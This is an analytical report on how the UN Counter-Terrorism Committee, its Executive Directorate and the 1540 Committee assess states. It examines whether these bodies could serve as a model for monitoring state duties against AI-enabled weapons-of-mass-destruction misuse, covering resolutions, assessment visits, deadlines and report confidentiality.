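# The Counter-Terrorism Committee and its Executive Directorate as a model for monitoring state duties on AI misuse

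## The two Security Council mandates and the idea of copying them for AI

The United Nations Security Council monitors what states do against terrorism through its Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC), on which all fifteen Council members sit. The Council set up the CTC in resolution 1373 of 28 September 2001, after the 9/11 attacks. It later gave the committee a standing expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), which assesses states and visits some of them. A second body, the 1540 Committee, is named after resolution 1540 of 28 April 2004. It monitors states' narrower duties to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people and groups who do not act under any state's lawful authority. It has few experts and uses lighter methods than the CTC.

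Governments and AI companies are now discussing international rules against using AI to make such weapons. If the Council ever made such rules binding, someone would have to check whether states complied, and these two committees are the obvious precedents. Contrary to common belief, the experts at CTED, which supports the stronger committee, cannot visit a country without its government's consent, and most of their reports on individual countries are confidential.

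### How the Council can bind every state

International law mostly works by consent. Governments negotiate a treaty, and each decides whether to join. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, however, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so they cannot opt out of a decision and their parliaments do not have to ratify it. The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII. Once it determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures ranging from sanctions to the use of force. Nine of the fifteen members must vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against.

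The Council had mostly used these powers on particular crises. According to the International Peace Institute's *Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED)*, the Council's earlier terrorism resolutions targeted specific countries, such as Sudan, Libya, or Afghanistan under the Taliban. Resolution 1373 named no country and had no end date. It required every government to include certain provisions in its criminal law, and resolution 1540 followed the same pattern three years later. This is why the resolutions were called "legislation". Some governments used the word to complain that fifteen states had written general law for everyone else.

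Only some provisions of such a resolution are binding, and their verbs show which. In the text of resolution 1540, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the duties to pass laws and impose controls follow the word "decides", while the request for a first report from states follows the weaker "calls upon". The reporting clause of resolution 1373 has the same form. Many accounts, including the International Peace Institute's, nonetheless describe reporting as an obligation, and states mostly treated it as one at first. The distinction matters to anyone copying the model, because a committee that depends on reports but can only request them has little recourse when states stop sending them.

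### Resolution 1373, and why the CTC needed a staff

Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025) identifies four main duties in resolution 1373. States must make terrorist acts crimes, suppress the financing of terrorism, stop terrorists moving across their borders, and prosecute those who take part. Suppressing financing includes freezing the assets of people who commit terrorist acts. States must also deny such people safe haven and refrain from supporting them in any way.

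The resolution did not define terrorism, so each state decides for itself whom its new laws cover. In October 2025, CTED was still holding meetings on how to define terrorist acts consistently with human rights law. A phrase like "the most capable models" would cause the same difficulty in a resolution on AI.

The Council created the CTC to monitor all this. States would report on what they had done, and the committee would read the reports and send back questions. The International Peace Institute counts 191 reports in the first round, one from every UN member at the time. By the fourth round, the number had fallen to 26.

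The institute gives two explanations for the decline. Governments disputed the Council's authority to pass open-ended legislation, and they were tired of writing reports because several counter-terrorism resolutions each required their own. A more basic weakness is that a government writing about itself can list the laws it has passed, but diplomats in New York have no good way to find out whether border guards or bank supervisors apply them. A committee of diplomats whose governments rotate on and off the Council also could not easily keep up with detailed files on nearly two hundred countries.

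The Council responded with resolution 1535 of 26 March 2004, which created CTED as a "special political mission", a UN body whose mandate the Council has to renew periodically. The fall in reporting was only part of the reason, and some of that fall probably came after CTED was created. In CTED's early years, the International Peace Institute put its size at about forty experts, in fields such as legislative drafting, terrorist financing, customs, policing and refugee law, with a budget of roughly $8 million a year from the UN's regular funds. These experts could hold a continuing dialogue with a government and, with its consent, visit to see for themselves.

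Resolution 1377, which the Council passed within weeks of resolution 1373, told the CTC to look for ways of helping states that lacked the means to comply. CTED took on much of this work, identifying what a country was missing and looking for a donor or an agency to supply it. For a poor state, this help may be the best reason to cooperate with an assessor.

### Resolution 1540 and its temporary committee

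Resolution 1540 addressed a gap in the weapons treaties, which deal mainly with what states themselves do. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to a 2003 speech to the General Assembly, in which President George W. Bush said the United States would seek a Council resolution making it a crime for non-state actors to spread weapons of mass destruction. An American draft then circulated among the five permanent members for months before the ten elected members or the public could debate it. More than a third of all UN members spoke in an open Council debate on 22 April 2004, and the Council adopted the text six days later.

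The resolution's three core paragraphs each impose a duty on states. States must not give any support to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons, and from attempting, assisting or financing such acts. They must also control the relevant materials at home by accounting for them, protecting them physically, policing the borders against trafficking, and licensing exports.

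Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" measures and leaves each state to work out what that means. A country with a large chemical industry and one with almost none can have quite different laws and both claim to comply. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes compliance hard to judge from outside. The resolution also cannot be interpreted in a way that conflicts with the existing weapons treaties or changes the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Biological weapons have no such agency, so the 1540 Committee has much less outside checking to rely on in the field where people worry most about AI.

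The Council gave the new committee a life of "no longer than two years". The committee had no standing directorate but could call on outside experts. This led to the small Group of Experts, which fills in a table of each state's laws, called the matrix. The Council extended the mandate by two years in April 2006 and has kept the committee going ever since. The committee soon heard the same complaints as the CTC. Reaching Critical Will noted that at a Council debate in February 2007, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued that small states found reporting difficult, and Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council acting as a legislature.

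### Why governments connect AI with these weapons

The main worry is that AI could spread expertise. Controls like those in resolution 1540 apply to materials and equipment, while a shortage of people with the right knowledge has also given some protection. France raised this concern when it brought the subject to the Council in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses ("dual-use" expertise) easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. If that is right, AI is a security question within the Council's remit.

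European law already reflects the same fear. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act covers "systemic risk" from the most advanced models, and that a standard example is lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that misuse, for instance by bioterrorists, was one of the two main risks. According to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also said that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities in biology and publishes its risk reports. An outside monitor would want to see such test results and reports.

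Others think the danger is overstated. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that calls for an agreement grew after American researchers used AI to design new viruses in August 2026, although those viruses attack only bacteria such as E. coli. Lewis accepts that AI makes it easier to design sophisticated weapons, but argues that biological weapons remain unpredictable, hard to deliver and able to infect the attacker, and that AI changes none of this. As evidence that they are rarely used, Lewis cites only two cases, in a salad bar and a subway car, omitting the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The point about delivery is fair, but it affects how likely an attack is more than whether the Council could act, because the Council adopted resolution 1540 as a preventive measure.

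### What the Council has done about AI so far

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. According to the United Nations' official summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, delegates discussed the technology's risks and rewards and called for an ethical and responsible governance framework. The United States convened a second meeting in December 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025. South Korea's debate, as Bruun and colleagues point out, was not meant to produce a decision, and the United States used it to reject global governance of AI.

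On 31 December 2025, four of the Security Council's fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security. France was the only permanent member among them. They pledged to "remain seized" of the subject, diplomatic language for keeping it under review, and insisted that uses of AI comply with international law. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that the four members took no direct position on AI governance in the statement. It considers this ambiguity useful because interested members can examine AI's effects on security without fighting over jurisdiction.

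On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. On 11 September it held a counter-terrorism briefing to mark 25 years since 9/11. Before the briefing, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) predicted that speakers would focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. The Council was also due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks, partly about the statement's wording on new technology. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and lack the force of a Chapter VII decision.

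Then, on 23 September, France chaired the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for common standards for testing models and for systems that would let states evaluate the most advanced models and verify each other's commitments. Verification is harder than prohibition, and the experience of CTED and the 1540 Committee is relevant to it.

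The permanent members disagreed widely. France urged states to write rules together within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes Russia's deputy ambassador as saying that each state should settle its own controls at national level. China's ambassador called for solidarity and cooperation, and for giving development and security equal weight. Either the American or the Russian objection could lead to a veto. A veto is less clearly likely if the text covers only terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, since the United States wrote the first draft of resolution 1540 and still leads the Council's drafting on counter-terrorism.

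At a further open debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres said that military AI was within reach of non-state armed groups and could amplify risks in the life sciences. He asked states to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

No draft resolution imposing duties on states over AI and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons had appeared publicly by early December 2026. One may still exist, since the draft of resolution 1540 also spent months among the permanent members before it became public. But the political conditions look poor. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026, concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus to create even a dedicated AI body, and recommends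 adapting the tools the Council already has. It also finds that the Council has yet to work out how AI fits the test in Article 39. This is a real obstacle for AI in general but a smaller one for weapons, because the Council affirmed in resolution 1540 that the proliferation of these weapons is a threat to international peace and security, whatever tools the proliferators use.

The existing committees deal with new technology, but their work is slow and non-binding. In October 2022 the CTC promised guiding principles on terrorists' use of new technology. According to Security Council Report, the principles on drones came out in December 2023 and those on financial technologies in January 2025. By the end of November 2025, work on the third set, covering information and communication technologies, had not begun.

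### Four duties to test the models against

With no text on the table, a comparison of monitoring systems needs something concrete to monitor. The four test-case duties below are illustrations. They are not a draft resolution, and nobody has proposed them to the Council as a package. Every state would have to:

1. make it a crime to use AI to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
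2. require developers of the most capable AI models to test whether their models can give such help, and to guard against it;
3. require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders;
4. require the protection of sensitive model weights, the trained parameters that make an AI model work and that anyone who copies them can run.

The criminal offence would add the least. A person who uses an AI system to help a terrorist group build a weapon is already assisting in what resolution 1540 requires states to forbid, so existing law may well be enough in many countries. A monitor could check this duty largely by reading statutes.

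Testing by developers is a different sort of duty because the state's compliance depends on what happens inside a handful of companies. The closest existing precedent is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most advanced models assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by default. Bruun and colleagues report that most major Western developers had signed it by January 2026, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had endorsed it. A Security Council duty would reach these firms through their governments.

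DNA firms make genetic material to order, and screening means checking what has been ordered, and by whom, before anything ships. This duty has little to do with AI, but it belongs on the list because a design on a computer, whether a person or an AI produced it, can do no harm until somebody makes it. It is also the duty closest to the controls on materials that the 1540 Committee already tracks.

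Protecting weights resembles the physical protection that resolution 1540 requires for dangerous materials, except that a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. The duty also conflicts with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, asked the Council at the September meeting for more use of open-source AI, so that a few companies and countries would not hold all the capability. States would have to decide which models were too sensitive to release before any monitor could tell whether they were protecting the right ones.

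## How the Counter-Terrorism Committee assesses a state

For two decades CTED has been judging, in a repeating cycle, whether governments carry out loosely worded duties. Its staff first assess a state from documents. If the CTC selects the state for a visit and the government agrees, a team spends a few days in the country and writes a report. The government later tells the committee what it has done about the report's recommendations, and CTED then assesses the state from documents again.

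### The desk assessment

Fewer and fewer states were sending reports, so in 2006 the CTC gave CTED the main responsibility for writing them, according to the chair of the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee (2013). CTED would write each report after visiting the state, which also made the reports more consistent.

Visits reach only some countries, so CTED also reviews states from New York. This desk assessment produces two documents. The longer one is the Detailed Implementation Survey (DIS), which CTED now completes online and calls the eDIS. According to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *The electronic Detailed Implementation Survey (eDIS) and the Overview of Implementation Assessment*, it has 77 questions, most with subquestions, and another 24 for states the CTC has already visited. The shorter one, the Overview of Implementation Assessment (OIA), draws on the survey to summarise how far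 the state meets the Council's requirements, what the CTC recommends and what technical help the state needs.

According to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments*, CTED fills in the survey with information from the state, international organisations and public sources. Its staff do not see anything for themselves at this stage, so they can still struggle to tell whether officials apply a law.

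CTED then sends both documents to the government and incorporates its feedback. The committee's stated reasons are accuracy and "ownership", presumably because a government is more likely to act on an assessment it helped to write. These aims can conflict, since an official may correct an out-of-date reference to a law but may also push for gentler wording about a law that nobody enforces. The committee's description does not include a rule for settling disagreements between the government and CTED.

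The CTC revised both documents in 2021, after the Council asked for better survey tools in resolution 2395 (2017). CTED also launched a password-protected online portal that January. It kept enough of the old survey to compare new answers with earlier ones, so its analysts can now follow one state over time or compare progress on a single subject across a region. The committee describes the collected surveys as the largest counter-terrorism database it knows of.

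These comparisons are useful only if assessors interpret the duties in the same way. CTED wrote a technical guide for this purpose in 2009 and has revised it several times. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Open briefing of the Counter-Terrorism Committee on the Technical guide* (2020) describes the latest version. That version covers every paragraph of resolution 1373 and of resolution 1624 on incitement to terrorism, and the main provisions of resolution 2178 on foreign terrorist fighters.

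The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee assesses a state by breaking general duties into things an assessor can look for. Its *Framework Document for CTC Visits to States* (2005), an early example, divided the duty to suppress terrorist financing into laws against money laundering, laws against financing terrorism, supervision of businesses outside the financial sector, oversight of the financial system, and ways of seizing and confiscating criminal assets. It did the same for anti-terrorism legislation, law enforcement, international cooperation and control of the country's territory.

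A government that wants a good assessment has reason to do what the guide describes, even though CTED does not claim that the guide creates new obligations. Its writers therefore influence what a vague duty comes to mean. If the Council required tests of AI models, the experts writing a similar guide would probably decide which models the duty covered and what counted as an adequate test.

Keeping the guide up to date takes considerable work. The Council adopted eight more counter-terrorism resolutions between the 2017 version and the one CTED presented in August 2020, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee holds Virtual Open Briefing on the updated "Technical guide"* (2020). They covered subjects such as biometrics and terrorists' abuse of information technology.

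### Selection, consent and preparation

CTED regards visits as its most important form of contact with governments. The CTC decides which states to visit. Under the committee's early *Procedures for CTC Visits to Member States*, CTED proposed a state, explained why a visit would be useful and listed the organisations that could help. CTED asked for the state's consent only after the committee had decided, so being selected does not guarantee a visit.

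In early 2011 the CTC agreed a list for the following three years (UN Security Council, 2012), but it now draws one up every year. *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), an independent review of the UN's counter-terrorism work, describes the selection as risk-based. Fifteen governments make the final choice, so it is political as well as technical.

CTED sends its request to visit through the state's permanent mission, its embassy to the UN in New York. If the government refuses, CTED does not visit but can still assess the state from documents.

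In February 2020 the CTC approved visits to 33 states. CTED completed two of them, to Equatorial Guinea and Qatar, before the pandemic stopped travel. Equatorial Guinea had been a member of the Security Council, and therefore of the CTC, until the end of 2019.

Once a government agrees, CTED puts together a team. Its own staff lead, and the executive director invites specialists from other bodies in consultation with the host. Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists the usual partners:

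- the International Civil Aviation Organisation (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organisation (IMO), the UN agencies for aviation and shipping;
- Interpol, the international police organisation;
- the World Customs Organization;
- the International Organisation for Migration;
- the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which helps states with legislation and criminal justice;
- the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT), which runs assistance projects and is separate from CTED.

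These specialists advise on the standards in their fields, help with preparation and contribute material to the report. CTED can therefore examine an airport without employing its own aviation inspectors. The arrangement requires that another body has already written a standard and trained people to apply it, as the aviation and customs bodies did long before CTED existed.

The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's guidance for visits during the pandemic, *Conducting hybrid assessment visits to some Member States pro tempore* (2021), lists the 1540 Committee's Group of Experts among the possible guests. A CTED visit can therefore already include people who monitor controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

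CTED and the host government agree on the dates and scope of the visit, the agencies the team will meet and the seniority of the officials. The 2005 framework recommends meeting people who do the work every day and have technical knowledge of it. The team may ask to see places such as border checkpoints, command rooms and operational units, but it has to arrange this before the trip, so there are no surprise inspections.

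The government also sends current laws, statistics and studies, while the team collects information from other governments, international organisations and other sources. CTED uses the desk assessment to decide which subjects need most attention, and checks whether another organisation already has a project on them. The UN pays for the team's travel. The host has to keep the team safe and may offer to help with transport and accommodation.

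### What happens on a visit

Canada's assessment is a well-documented example, although the pandemic split it into two parts. According to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts assessment visit to Canada*, CTED held the virtual part in May 2021, and its delegation visited Canada from 6 to 10 February 2023.

The CTC had approved such "hybrid" visits as a temporary measure in November 2020. CTED would send questionnaires in advance and discuss several main subjects with officials online over about five days. A team would later visit the country for further discussions and to check what it could not verify remotely, for instance at an airport, seaport, border post or prison. The committee said this would not set a precedent for normal times. It evidently did not think video calls with officials could replace seeing how a control works.

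The head of CTED's section for the Americas and Asia Pacific led the delegation to Canada. The other members came from CTED, UNOCT, ICAO, the IMO, Interpol and the team that monitors UN sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State. They met federal, provincial and municipal officials in Montréal, Ottawa and Toronto. They also visited Montréal-Trudeau airport, the Port of Montréal and the land crossing into the United States at Saint-Bernard-de-Lacolle, so the aviation and maritime specialists could see facilities in their fields.

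The discussions covered legislation and criminal justice, international cooperation, money laundering and terrorist financing, policing, borders, and efforts to counter violent extremism. The team also asked about human rights and the role of women. The list has grown from five subjects in 2005, mainly because the Council has kept adopting resolutions. Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025) counts more than 40 since 2001. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who wrote the article, worked at CTED and later represented the United Kingdom on the CTC. She writes that assessment reports have grown longer as a result of the added resolutions.

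In other countries, teams have travelled outside the capital. In Benin in March 2023, they visited the Akpro-Missérété prison and talked to its administrators, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts first assessment visit to Benin*. In Cameroon in March 2025, they went to three towns in the Far North Region.

CTED can also hear from people outside government, within limits. In Canada it held a round table with academics and civil society groups at the University of Toronto's Munk School on how Canada's counter-terrorism measures affect human rights. Ahmad represented the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association there (Ahmad, 2023, *Submission for the UN Counter-Terrorism Executive Directorate Assessment Visit*), and the association followed up with a written submission dated 4 March. Under the CTC's timetable, the team's preliminary findings were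 due on 24 February and the draft report on 27 March, so the submission was too late for the preliminary findings but could still have influenced the draft report.

Canada was a favourable case. Resolution 2395 directs CTED to consult experts from civil society, universities and the private sector "at the behest of" the state under assessment, so the government has to want the consultation. CTED also limits what it tells the authorities about whom it has met, to protect those people from reprisals. This precaution is necessary, but Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues, who drew on discussions with more than 100 civil society organisations, governments and UN representatives, argue that it leads to selective participation and often leaves out the people most affected by abusive measures. They conclude that an assessment may record a state's laws but capture only part of their effect on people.

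The same wording would matter a lot for AI, where compliance would mostly depend on companies. If a monitor could meet company staff only when their government wanted it to, it might assess the written rules in a country that hosts a leading AI developer without ever speaking to the people who follow them.

On the last day, the team presents its main findings in a closing session and hears the government's response. It also asks the government to agree on which kinds of technical help should come first. If the state lacks capacity, the team asks for general approval to start arranging help immediately.

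This reflects the original purpose of the visits. Under the 2005 framework, experts should consider a state's means and difficulties, and work out whether technical help could correct a shortcoming. If the state could do more with what it already has, they should recommend that it does so. The distinction is useful because a state that needs technical help needs a donor, while one that could do more with its existing means needs pressure, and the CTC has much more to offer states that need help.

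### Four types of visit

The current categories come from the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Updated guidelines for enhancing the Committee's post-visit follow-up* (2018):

- A comprehensive visit covers the full range of the state's counter-terrorism duties. CTED made one to Austria in November 2025, its first comprehensive visit there.
- A focused or regional visit covers selected topics. In October 2026, for example, a team went to Lebanon to look at criminal justice and law enforcement. CTED often returns after such a visit to examine other subjects.
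- A follow-up visit looks at what the state did about earlier recommendations, and at new threats and measures since then. The team that went to Jamaica in June 2026 was following up a visit from 2017.
- An advocacy visit also concentrates on the topics in its agenda. The guidelines name this type but do not define it any further.

The committee can also approve other types of visit. CTED has made "consultation visits" by invitation. It went to Australia and New Zealand in November 2022 to exchange information, four years after assessing both countries, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *CTED concludes consultation visits to Australia and New Zealand*.

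These visits are short. According to the announcements collected in the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessment Visit*, the comprehensive visit to Hungary took three days, from 16 to 18 June 2025, and a two-day follow-up visit to Norway began the next morning. Austria's comprehensive visit took four days, and the on-site part of Canada's visit took five. A team with three days to cover everything from asylum law to airport security can only look at a sample, so it depends heavily on its preparation and on what the government chooses to show it.

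### From the visit to an adopted report

The CTC wrote its first visit rules in 2005, tightened the timetable in 2018 and issued a new framework in July 2020. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *CTC Visit Framework* gives the new framework's full title, which names six resolutions that visits now cover, up from one in 2005.

Suppose a team visits a state from Monday 1 March to Friday 5 March 2027. The dates below follow the cycle that the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee currently describes. The adoption date is assumed because the committee gives no clear deadline for its own decision. The last row also assumes that the 15 months start on the same day as the nine months.

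| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The visit ends | | 5 March 2027 |
| The team sends preliminary findings to the CTC | 2 weeks after the visit | 19 March 2027 |
| CTED sends the state a full draft report | 45 days after the visit | 19 April 2027 |
| The state comments on the draft | 30 days | 19 May 2027 |
| CTED considers the comments and submits the report to the CTC | 15 days | 3 June 2027 |
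| The CTC adopts the report and sends it to the state | | 1 July 2027 (assumed) |
| The state identifies anything it wants to keep confidential | 30 days | 31 July 2027 |
| The state reports what it has done | 9 months after receiving the report | 1 April 2028 |
| The state briefs the CTC in person, if the committee asks | 15 months | 1 October 2028 |

The preliminary findings contain an analysis of the terrorist threat, the main facts, initial recommendations and a list of technical needs. CTED presents them to the committee with the visited state and the partner organisations in the room. The partners can start designing assistance while CTED writes the full report, so a state that needs help with border controls does not have to wait for the committee to agree on the report's wording.

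The state can influence the report at several stages. It hears the findings at the closing session, attends the presentation in New York and comments on the draft. Since October 2008, it can also meet committee members informally before they consider the report. The committee can adopt the report without first holding this meeting, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Decisions Taken by the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) Related to the Framework Document* (2008), so a state cannot block adoption by declining to attend.

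In 2005 the report was supposed to contain factual findings "agreed to by the visited state". The 2018 guidelines instead provide for the report to include the state's observations and responses, so CTED can record a disagreement without resolving it.

CTC members may amend CTED's draft before they adopt it, and the committee then sends the amended text to the state as its own report. A visit report may therefore differ from what the experts originally wrote. The committee normally decides at a formal meeting. In urgent cases it can use a no-objection procedure, under which the report is adopted unless a member objects in time, and any member can ask for a discussion first. UNOCT may send an observer to hear CTED present its findings, but the observer must leave before the members deliberate.

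### How the deadlines have changed

The CTC has revised its timetable several times. Its *Guidelines of the Counter-Terrorism Committee for post-visit follow-up* (2012), issued between the 2005 and 2018 versions, allowed more time at almost every stage.

| Stage | 2005 | 2012 | 2018 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First findings reach the CTC | 30 days | 30 days | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Draft report reaches the state | no separate deadline | 2 months after the visit | 45 days after the visit | 45 days after the visit |
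| The state comments | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| CTED revises | 15 days | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| The state reports its steps | 90 days | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |

In 2018 the committee went back to the shorter periods for comments and revision. But every version has given governments longer than the one before to report on what they have done, and they now have three times as long as in 2005. There is a good case for this, since few parliaments can amend a criminal code in 90 days, and governments given an early deadline mostly report promises. However, it also means that the CTC learns about results late. In the imagined case, the state first reports on its progress almost 13 months after the team flew home.

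Translation can add to the delay. Under the 2018 guidelines, if a state's official language was Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish, its six months began only when the committee sent it the report with a translation.

Visits can take much longer than the timetable allows. Fink writes in Global Observatory that CTED sometimes finalises reports long after the visit, "if ever". She doesn't say how often this happens, but she has seen the process from inside both CTED and the committee. Indonesia gave the CTC an oral briefing in February 2022 on developments since a visit in July 2019, although the pandemic explains some of the delay. It was only the sixth state to give such a briefing, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessment Visit*.

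### When a state does not answer

A state can go silent at two points, and the 2018 guidelines provide for both.

Suppose the imagined government has sent no comments on the draft by 19 May 2027. It can ask in writing for more time, and the committee can grant up to 30 extra days, which would move the deadline to 18 June. If the government does not ask, CTED has one week to explain the delay to the committee and propose what to do. The reason might be a war or a political transition. The committee may then adopt the report without the state's comments. If members do not want to do so, one of the committee's vice-chairs arranges a meeting with the state's representatives to work out how to proceed.

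After adoption, the state is supposed to report what it has done. If the report is three months late, a vice-chair should meet the state's representatives and tell the committee the outcome. Under the present nine-month deadline, that meeting would take place in July 2028, about 16 months after the visit. The guidelines contain no further step if the state still does not answer.

The rules of 2005, 2012 and 2018 and the committee's current description of the cycle list no fine, loss of rights or other penalty. The rules also contain no step that automatically refers a state to the Security Council for punishment. The Council could still use its Chapter VII powers, but that would require a separate decision, which any permanent member could veto.

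The only automatic penalty is for ignoring the draft, since the committee can then adopt the report without the state's corrections. Otherwise, a state's incentive to cooperate depends on whether it wants assistance or cares what the fifteen Council members think of it. Both can be strong motives for a small country with weak institutions. They probably matter less to the governments that host the leading AI companies, because those governments are rich and some hold a veto.

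A state that responds returns to the ordinary cycle of desk assessments. CTED updates its survey and overview, paying particular attention to what the state has done about the recommendations. The 2018 guidelines also required CTED to report to the CTC on the state's progress within 12 months of adoption, so that it would not rely only on the government's account.

### How many states CTED reaches

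By September 2024, CTED had made more than 205 visits to over 119 of the UN's 193 member states, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *What We Do*. The total includes 11 virtual parts of hybrid visits, so CTED made somewhat fewer actual trips. It still gave the same total in late 2026.

By a rough count, later announcements bring the total to at least 216 visits. CTED's head, Natalia Gherman, told the Security Council in February 2026 that her staff had visited seven states in 2025: Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia. A visit to Tajikistan was under way as she spoke (United Nations, *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*, 2026). Italy followed in March and Jamaica in June, and the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee reported the visit to Lebanon in October.

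CTED has still never visited roughly 70 member states. The published totals do not separate governments that refused a visit from those that CTED never asked, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from the consent rule and how much from a shortage of staff and time.

The pace is slow in either case. CTED averaged about ten visits a year between 2005 and 2024. At the 2025 rate of seven, it would need more than 27 years to visit every member state once, and some visits are repeats. Italy waited eleven years between its first visit and the follow-up, and Jamaica waited nine. A gap that long may be tolerable for checking whether a country has a suitable criminal law, but it would be useless for checking how a company tests its AI models, since the company would have replaced them many times by then. But only a few countries host developers of the most capable models, so even seven visits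 a year might be enough to see each of those countries annually if the committee concentrated on them.

Recent figures for the system's cost are difficult to find. The International Peace Institute's figures of about forty experts and $8 million a year date from CTED's early years. For comparison, Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues put UNOCT's regular budget for 2026 at about $10.2 million, after a cut of 15.5 per cent. UNOCT also receives large voluntary contributions.

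On 29 December 2025 the Council unanimously extended CTED's mandate until 5 January 2029. Security Council Report (2025) describes the date as an apparent compromise between the United States, which wanted the mandate to end in March 2028, and the other fourteen members, which preferred the usual four years.

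## Which findings are published and who can read the rest

CTED records the gaps in each state's laws and practice but publishes no country-by-country list of them. Its findings about a state usually stay with that state's government, the CTC and sometimes other UN bodies. A few governments have released their reports, including Finland after a visit in 2019 and Hungary in July 2026.

### Who can read each document

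| Document | Who can read it | What the state controls |
|---|---|---|
| State's own reports, 2001–2006 | Anyone | The content, since it wrote them |
| State's own reports after 2006 | The CTC and CTED | The content |
| Desk assessment | The state, CTED and the CTC | It can comment on the text |
| Full visit report | The state, CTED and the CTC | Whether to publish it |
| Visit report for UN agencies | UNOCT and selected staff of partner bodies | What to leave out, or whether to share it at all |
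| Global survey (ended in 2021) | Anyone | Nothing directly, but the survey does not name states that fall short |

The system was more open at the start. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee still has the national reports from 2001 to 2006 on its website, but it does not publish later ones. This changed around the time CTED took over most of the assessment work. By then, governments were responding to CTED's questions and criticisms, so publishing their replies might have revealed its findings.

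Resolution 2395 of December 2017 began a partial return to openness, mainly within the UN. According to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee, the Council now directs CTED to share its country assessments with UNOCT and other UN counter-terrorism agencies unless the state asks it not to. The state can also keep passages out of the agencies' version.

In *Hungary makes the Counter-Terrorism Committee’s assessment visit report public* (2026), CTED describes the rule more strictly, saying that UN partners and aid providers receive a report only with the visited state's consent. If a government does not reply, the report could be shared under the first version of the rule but not under CTED's. CTED's wording suggests that in practice it waits for consent.

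### The 52 reports on the restricted platform

CTED shares these reports through the Global Counter-Terrorism Coordination Platform, a password-protected website that opened in March 2020. The platform serves the Counter-Terrorism Compact, an arrangement through which UN bodies and their partners coordinate their work. The UN Counter-Terrorism Compact (2025) counted 1,050 registered contacts in autumn 2025, from 139 member states, 46 Compact entities and 14 international and regional organisations.

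Contacts from member states may not be able to open a visit report. CTED's *Facilitation of Technical Assistance* lists the readers as UNOCT and the designated contacts of the Compact entities, and does not mention member states' contacts. A government that wants to pay for another country's border equipment may therefore have to ask that country for its report. CTED also posts what technical help states need, so an agency can learn that a country wants training for prosecutors without reading the criticism that led to the request.

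The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee says that CTED has put 52 visit reports on the platform. That is about a quarter of the 205 visits up to September 2024, but the share of reports that states have agreed to release may differ. The committee does not date the figure of 52, and the 205 visits include the virtual parts of hybrid visits, which would not normally produce separate reports. CTED may also not have finished the reports on some visits, and a state can consent to release only part of a report.

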